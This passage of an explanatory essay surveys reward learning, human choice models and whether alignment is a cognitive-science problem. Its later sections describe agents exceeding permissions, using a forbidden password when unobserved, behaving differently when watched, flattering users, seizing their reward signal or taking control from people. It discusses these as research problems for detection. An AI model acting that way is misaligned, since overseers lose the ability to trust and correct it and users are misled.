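Bernheim and Rangel's rule is less vulnerable to the objection because it ranks only what a person chooses consistently. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents this as an advantage over methods that need unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives, but anyone who discards suspect choices still has to decide which ones are suspect. Thoma (2020) argues that the framework can withstand the criticism if economists rethink its foundations. Sugden would instead judge policies by the opportunities they give people, but *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) argues that this approach has limitations too.

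Purification is easier to justify for the smoker than for Joe. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two systems, one far-sighted and one driven by cues, may reasonably represent a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Their objection is much stronger against treating every inconsistency as this kind of failure.

### Reasons and values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a person with no biases might lack the complete set of preferences that a reward function describes. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think that neither option is better, but also that the two are not equally good.

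An extra $100 a year would be enough to make her move if she were exactly indifferent, but it probably won't help her decide if she can't compare freedom with security. A reward function can't represent this inability to compare, because one option's score must be higher than the other's or the two must be equal. A learner that saw her choose each option half the time would give them equal scores. An assistant that maximised those scores would then choose the move abroad if it came with the extra $100.

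Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two studies, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. They suggest representing these preferences with several rewards, or with a range of values instead of a single number.

They also argue that preferences come from reasons, which a ranking leaves out. If the smoker wants to quit to save money, free cigarettes would solve her problem. If she wants to quit for her health, they would make it worse. A learner that knows only that she prefers quitting can't predict which she would say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose a human model with three stages:

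1. The person evaluates each option by several standards, such as pleasure, health and cost.
2. She weighs these evaluations against one another where she can, in a way that depends on the situation, and leaves some options unranked.
3. She decides what to do, given this possibly incomplete ranking.

In principle, a learner could infer the standards from her decisions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information. They suggest combining the model with what language models have learned about words such as "helpful" and "healthy".

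Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role, instead of making it maximise anyone's preferences. They argue that RLHF already does something like this, because raters who judge how well an answer follows instructions are applying a standard for good answers, not reporting what they want for themselves. A general assistant would have to meet the standards of a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think should come from agreement among the people affected. It would admit when it is unsure what someone values, leave hard choices to that person, avoid manipulating them, and respect other people's interests.

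For the smoker, such an assistant might book the course, remind her of her plan when she asks for cigarettes, and then do as she decides. But the proposed standards can conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, which may favour refusing to order the cigarettes. They also write that an assistant should respect her autonomy, which favours ordering them. The people who write the standard would have to resolve this conflict. The assistant would still need a model of the human, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect it to learn each user's preferences to help her.

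### Desires, preferences and reward signals

Butlin distinguishes several ways people value things, each of which an AI system could try to learn. The last column of the table shows how his categories apply to the smoker.

| Way of valuing | Examples | What a learner might find |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to choose | What she would buy or do | She usually buys cigarettes |
| Evaluative attitudes | Desires, judgements, intentions | She desires a cigarette, judges that quitting is better, and intends to quit in January |
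| Values represented in the brain | Learned values of actions and outcomes | Lighting up after coffee has a high value |
| Dispositions to treat things as valuable | Innate reward, capacity for pleasure | Relief from craving is rewarding |

These can all be true at once, so better measurement would not remove the differences between them. Even within the second row, she wants to take one action but judges another to be better.

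Butlin's test for choosing between them is whether a life that scored highly on the chosen measure would be good for the person living it. A life that scored highly on innate reward would probably include plenty of food, good company and little physical suffering. It might even include learning, since some researchers think progress in learning is itself rewarding. Butlin thinks achievement and the development of abilities are the goods most likely to be missing.

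A more serious problem is that direct brain stimulation might also score highly. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the reward signal comes from outside the agent. But a person's brain generates its own reward signals, so on one interpretation the agent is only a part of her mind, and stimulating the rest of her brain could give that part everything it seeks. Many philosophers deny that such a life would be good, just as they deny that a life of simulated experiences in Robert Nozick's "experience machine" would be good. Butlin's test gives a reason to reject such targets, but it relies on another normative assumption about what makes a life good.

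### The case for keeping preferences

Preferences are still a sensible target for many systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can work for a limited task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. A reward function is also far more compact than a long list of comparisons. For longer-term help, they see a partial solution in informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if she knew more and thought more.

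Respecting people's preferences also protects them from others who think they know better. Infante and colleagues compare a parent who limits a small child's chocolate with a planner who corrects an adult's mistakes. The parent openly overrules what the child wants, whereas the planner can claim to be carrying out the adult's own wishes, even if the supposed mistake is a mistake only in the planner's opinion. This risk grows with the power of the system making the corrections. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system maximising the reward function it attributes to an irrational person could get more of that reward by taking control away from her. The more of her behaviour it counts as mistaken, the larger its expected gain from doing so.

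Standards for good assistants don't remove this risk, because somebody has to write them. An engineer who keeps preferences as the target can at least test some inferences by asking the person or offering her the choice again. This is a good reason to give her consistent choices a lot of weight, but it helps less with the smoker, whose choices conflict.

### What psychology can settle

Psychologists could learn a lot about a smoker. They could ask her every week for six months whether she wants to quit, to see how stable the wish is. They could randomly vary the time since her last cigarette, to see how much craving affects her choice. They could also present the best arguments on both sides and record what she endorses afterwards, then repeat this on another day with the arguments in a different order.

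The results could narrow the dispute. Suppose her wish to quit is steady, disappears only during cravings, persists after she hears the arguments for smoking, and leads her to accept a treatment that removes the cravings. Most of the tests above would then favour quitting. An assistant would have much less reason to override her if she expressed the wish to quit only when her doctor was in the room.

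No result would show that her calm hours should count for more than her evenings in the bar. Someone who thinks they should could accept all the same data as someone who gives equal weight to the pleasure of each moment. Similarly, a complete theory of loss aversion could explain the whole $4 gap between the sellers and the choosers without showing what a mug is worth to either group.

An engineer could rely less on any one assumption by working out what the assistant should do under each of several. The assistant would act when the result is the same under all of them and ask the person when it isn't. It could sell the mug for $8 without asking, but would ask first if the offer was $5. It would also ask the smoker before ordering cigarettes, but she may say no at breakfast and yes at midnight, so someone would have to decide when it should ask.

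## The dispute over whether alignment is partly a cognitive science problem

Psychologists can't decide for an assistant when to take a smoker at her word, but they might still do much of the other work that alignment requires. Researchers disagree about how much, partly because someone who calls alignment a cognitive science problem may be making any of three claims:

- Reward learning needs better models of how people choose.
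- Developers need experiments on people to design feedback they can trust.
- Researchers should study AI systems themselves with the methods of cognitive science.

A developer can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, she might think formulas for human error are hopeless but still want to know whether raters judge better after talking to each other.

### Who makes each claim

Ho and Griffiths argue for modelling human choice. Engineers often ask them for the latest model of human behaviour in a form that fits into a control system, and they have to answer that no such model exists. Engineers need a model that predicts accurately and also works in untested situations, but past theories have tended to do only one of these well. Expected utility theory applies to any decision, but people violate it. The biases that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s describe people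 better in particular situations, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new one. Ho and Griffiths hope that resource rationality can combine the strengths of both approaches.

They were writing for robotics engineers. In a 2024 talk, *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, Kirk similarly complains that alignment research began by assuming that people's preferences are stable and don't depend on context.

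In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued for experiments on people. Their main example is debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The method produces honest systems only if honest arguments win, which depends on the judge. Language models in 2019 could not hold such a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed having people debate in place of the AI systems.

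They had already tried this informally, with experts debating theoretical computer science in front of lay judges. In one debate, even the judge who had been in the room believed the liar, because she had misunderstood the question and the honest expert never found out. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the truthful expert. Two debates prove very little, but it seems unlikely that a better formula for choosing between answers would have led them to let the judge ask questions.

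Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) by October 2025, when he gave the talk published as *bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*. AISI researchers have developed the programme further. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) propose a half-day workshop on four questions: what alignment should aim at, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how contact with AI systems changes people's values, and what human feedback measures. The supervision question continues Irving and Askell's work. The feedback question is closer to Ho and Griffiths's work because it concerns how to interpret and correct biased ratings. Experiments can only partly answer what alignment should aim at. The proposal is a call for research and contains no results, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that cognitive science has so far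 played a limited role in how developers build the most advanced systems.

Some of the same researchers, now with Irving, argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement enters at every stage of training, from choosing data to auditing the finished system. They identify five weaknesses in human judgement: bias, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would otherwise have happened, and too little expertise to check the work.

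In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue for studying AI systems as psychologists study people. They say that language models are now hard to understand in much the same way as the human mind, so techniques from cognitive science may work on both. Such research doesn't require a reward learner, a rater or any interest in how people choose.

### Whether enough data makes theory unnecessary

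A developer may object that a large model trained on human writing can already predict people's errors, whether or not anyone can write down a theory of them. Research on predicting people's choices between gambles supports this objection. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles as training data, in which models by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. When a later competition supplied 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. The trend continued with the much larger dataset of Peterson and colleagues.

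Language models learn from far more evidence about people than that. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) sets out the case for using them as models of human thought, which is that their internal representations often resemble human ones even though they learn differently from children. Centaur's accuracy across many experiments also supports this use.

The best reply is that a reward learner has to infer people's rewards as well as predict their choices. In Shah and colleagues' maze experiments, the network that predicted moves best inferred rewards that were nearly useless. *Position* (2026) adds that when an uninterpretable network models people's choices, nobody can check how much its reasoning overlaps with theirs.

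Researchers can also combine theory and data. Ho and Griffiths describe how Mayank Agrawal and colleagues used more than 10 million answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about which pedestrians a self-driving car should hit if it can't avoid a collision. The researchers used a machine-learning model to find flaws in a simpler, readable model, which they revised until it performed about as well. The simpler model shows what drives people's answers, which matters for deciding how the car should behave. If people's answers turned out to depend on whether a pedestrian was crossing illegally, a regulator could decide whether the car's behaviour should depend on it too.

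Chatbots may also be worse models of people than the raw language models they come from. Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, agreed to give a talk called "Post-training makes language models less human-like" at Voudouris and colleagues' workshop. A title is not evidence, but if the claim is right, chatbots are not the best stand-ins for people, even though they are the easiest models to question.

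The objection is strong against attempts to specify every human bias by hand. Where data are plentiful, neural networks will probably predict people's choices better than hand-written models do. Theory would still have a smaller role in supplying the assumptions that separate what people want from the mistakes they make, and in predicting choices in situations where there are no data.

### Better answers instead of better models of bad ones

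If raters are in a hurry, a developer could give them more time instead of modelling their haste. Irving and Askell stress this freedom to change how judgments are collected. Social scientists usually want to describe how people behave in ordinary life, but a developer wants the best answers people can give, and can therefore train judges, remove unreliable ones, or stop asking questions that people answer badly.

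It is less clear which changes help. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda for outside scientists, lists as an open question whether giving raters more time to reflect improves training, since it also means fewer labels. The drift-diffusion model illustrates the tradeoff. With a drift of 0.4, a hurried rater with a threshold of 0.5 is right 60% of the time, and a patient one with a threshold of 1 is right 69% of the time but takes almost four times as long. Three hurried raters could vote using the same total time, and their majority would be right 65% of the time. The patient rater is slightly more accurate in this example, but extra time doesn't help if the better answer differs in a way that nobody notices.

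Help from an AI system might reveal such differences. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 416 raters, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deception. The researchers counted the most common answer among three raters as a committee's verdict.

Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, on 65.3%. But they often got different items wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right on 78.0%. The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table compares the committees, with and without help,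 to the model that helped them.

| Kind of help | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Task divided into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the committees corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who chose from the list rarely picked the right one, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one. On a set of questions about lying language models, they picked it 11% of the time. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with divided tasks.

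Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. The assistants also couldn't search the web, and other kinds of help may work better. Still, the result suggests that replacing modelling with better feedback is risky. If raters tend to adopt the assistant's errors, a learner that treats their agreement with the assistant as independent evidence will be overconfident. To correct for this, it needs an estimate of how readily people defer, which is a fact about human choice.

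### Judges who know less than the system they judge

Researchers fit and test models of human error mostly on questions whose answers they know. People may err differently when they judge the work of a system that knows much more than they do. Irving and Askell suspect that debate would correct the mistakes of judges above some threshold of quality and amplify the mistakes of those below it, but they don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

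Majority voting also has a threshold. If each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time and they err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The votes look equally decisive in both cases, so a developer without another source of truth can't tell which case they are in. Judges' errors may also not be independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that human researchers share biases and AI research agents share training, so work on tasks that are hard to supervise will contain systematic errors that nobody detects.

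Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, offer the best reply. They assume that an evaluator rates an AI system on what she believes it did, adding up the value she places on each feature she thinks is present. In one early experiment, evaluators watching a video rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learning algorithm given the evaluators' beliefs could infer that they valued grasping, and reward actual grasping instead.

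Suppose an evaluator can't follow difficult proofs, so she assumes neat ones are correct and messy ones are wrong. She rates the neat ones 6 and the messy ones 0, from which the learner can infer only that correctness and neatness together are worth 6 to her. If she also checks a messy but easy proof, finds it correct and rates it 5, the learner can infer that correctness is worth 5 and neatness 1. A difficult proof that is neat but wrong is therefore worth 1 to her, although she would rate it 6.

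The learner still has to find out that the difficult proof is wrong, which the evaluator can't do. Lang and Forré suggest building the model of the evaluator's beliefs from a large AI model, whose internal representations might translate into the features people care about. Their work is theoretical, and they call this proposal preliminary. If it worked, psychology would help establish how much people mind an error, but finding the error would be a machine learning problem.

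Some failures of supervision don't depend on how capable the system is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Existing research on attention should be useful here.

### What developers use

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the Bradley-Terry formula as the basis of the most common way to train a reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the formula is useful because it is simple to train with, and that it leaves out fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values. A developer could be using a richer model of human choice without publishing it, but general accounts of the field don't indicate that this is normal.

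Developers can also rely less on hurried raters by using reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this method, in which a language model compares answers by applying a "constitution", a set of human-written principles. This makes modeling tired raters less urgent, but people's biases can still enter when they write the principles and check that the language model applies them as intended.

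Researchers have rarely tested richer models on the kind of data developers collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports that the standard datasets for language models don't yet include response times, though collecting them would take very little effort. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues mathematically that choices alone can't always reveal the preferences of a new kind of person, and that adding response times under a drift-diffusion model solves this.

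*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times without relying on an exact formula to convert them into preference strength. Three seconds may be quick for one rater and slow for another, so the method ranks each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. A choice that can't be compared with others is treated as it would be under Bradley-Terry. In simulations, the method matched Bradley-Terry using 61% to 83% of the data. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators, instead of response times, as the sign of a strong preference, and they report that this also made learning more efficient. These results are good evidence that information about preference strength helps, but they don't show whether real response times provide that information.

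Xing examined real votes on chatbots, but the contradictions in them were small. Nobody has yet shown that a cognitive model improves a widely used chatbot. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because most of the data needed to test it don't exist. A developer could learn a lot with little effort by recording response times for a few months.

### Studying the brain's rewards instead of people's choices

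Steven Byrnes also thinks that alignment needs research on human minds, but he would study what the brain finds rewarding instead of how people choose. He expects developers to return to AI systems that learn mainly from reward, as he believes brains do. A tiny change to the reward function can completely change what such a system learns to do. For example, a program that receives 1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing becomes very good at winning, but swapping the signs would make it very good at losing.

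People have innate rewards too, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes locates them mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and thinks they also produce compassion and the desire to follow norms. If neuroscientists could explain how they do this, engineers might be able to give an AI system rewards that make it care about people. He complains that neuroscientists have put nearly all their effort into studying how the brain learns from rewards rather than the rewards themselves.

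He doubts, without being certain, that IRL would help with the dangers that worry him most:

- A system that built its own picture of the world would have no label to show which part of that picture is a person, or what that person values.
- It might seize control of its own reward signal.
- It might stop deferring to people once it had learned all it could from them.
- Algorithms compatible with IRL might be much less powerful than brain-like ones.

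He also questions whether it is progress for a system to learn what a particular person wants at the moment and then adopt the same goal.

Much of this depends on Byrnes's forecast, since he accepts that aligning the systems he predicts is very different from aligning today's language models. Human social motives are also an uncertain template, because they make people kind only some of the time. Byrnes's research might explain how to make a system care about people, but the system would still need a model of them to work out what they want. A friend who cares about the smoker may buy her cigarettes or hide them, depending on what he thinks she wants.

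### Systems that know what people want and do something else

The most serious objection to treating alignment as a problem of reading people is that many failures may come from systems that model accurately what people want but don't pursue it. Byrnes points out that a penalty for doing something wrong is in practice a penalty for getting caught. For example, suppose an agent can finish a job faster by using a password it has been told not to touch. Training gives it 3 points for the time saved and takes away 10 if a supervisor notices, which happens one time in ten. Using the password earns 2 points on average, so training will encourage it. The supervisor's wishes are already clear, and a more accurate model of them would not make her notice more often.

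In 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that agents had sometimes gone beyond what they had permission to do. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), a speculative paper, also cites research in which models behaved differently when they believed someone was observing them. A model that does this can evidently tell which behaviour people would object to.

An agent may exceed its authorised limits because it didn't understand that they applied, so doing so doesn't always show bad motives. A mistake about people can also produce a system with the wrong motives. For example, chatbots often tell users what they want to hear. If raters prefer flattering answers and a reward model treats those choices as a sign of quality, training will produce flattery even in a chatbot that can predict that the user would be better off with the truth. A better model of human choice could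 have prevented that failure, but it wouldn't help in the password case.

A researcher could try to tell these cases apart by asking the agent in a separate session whether the action is allowed. If it says no but takes the action anyway, it probably understood the limit. But its answer is only more behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to AI systems as well as to people.

This may be where the methods of cognitive science are most useful for studying AI systems themselves, because researchers can do things to a language model that they can't do to a person. According to a talk in MathPsych's *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), they can read off the probability of every possible answer, repeat a test without the model learning from it or getting tired, and alter the model's internal structure. They could run an agent a thousand times on the same job and change only whether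 a supervisor seems to be watching. If the agent used the password only when no supervisor seemed to be watching, they would have good evidence that it had understood the instruction.
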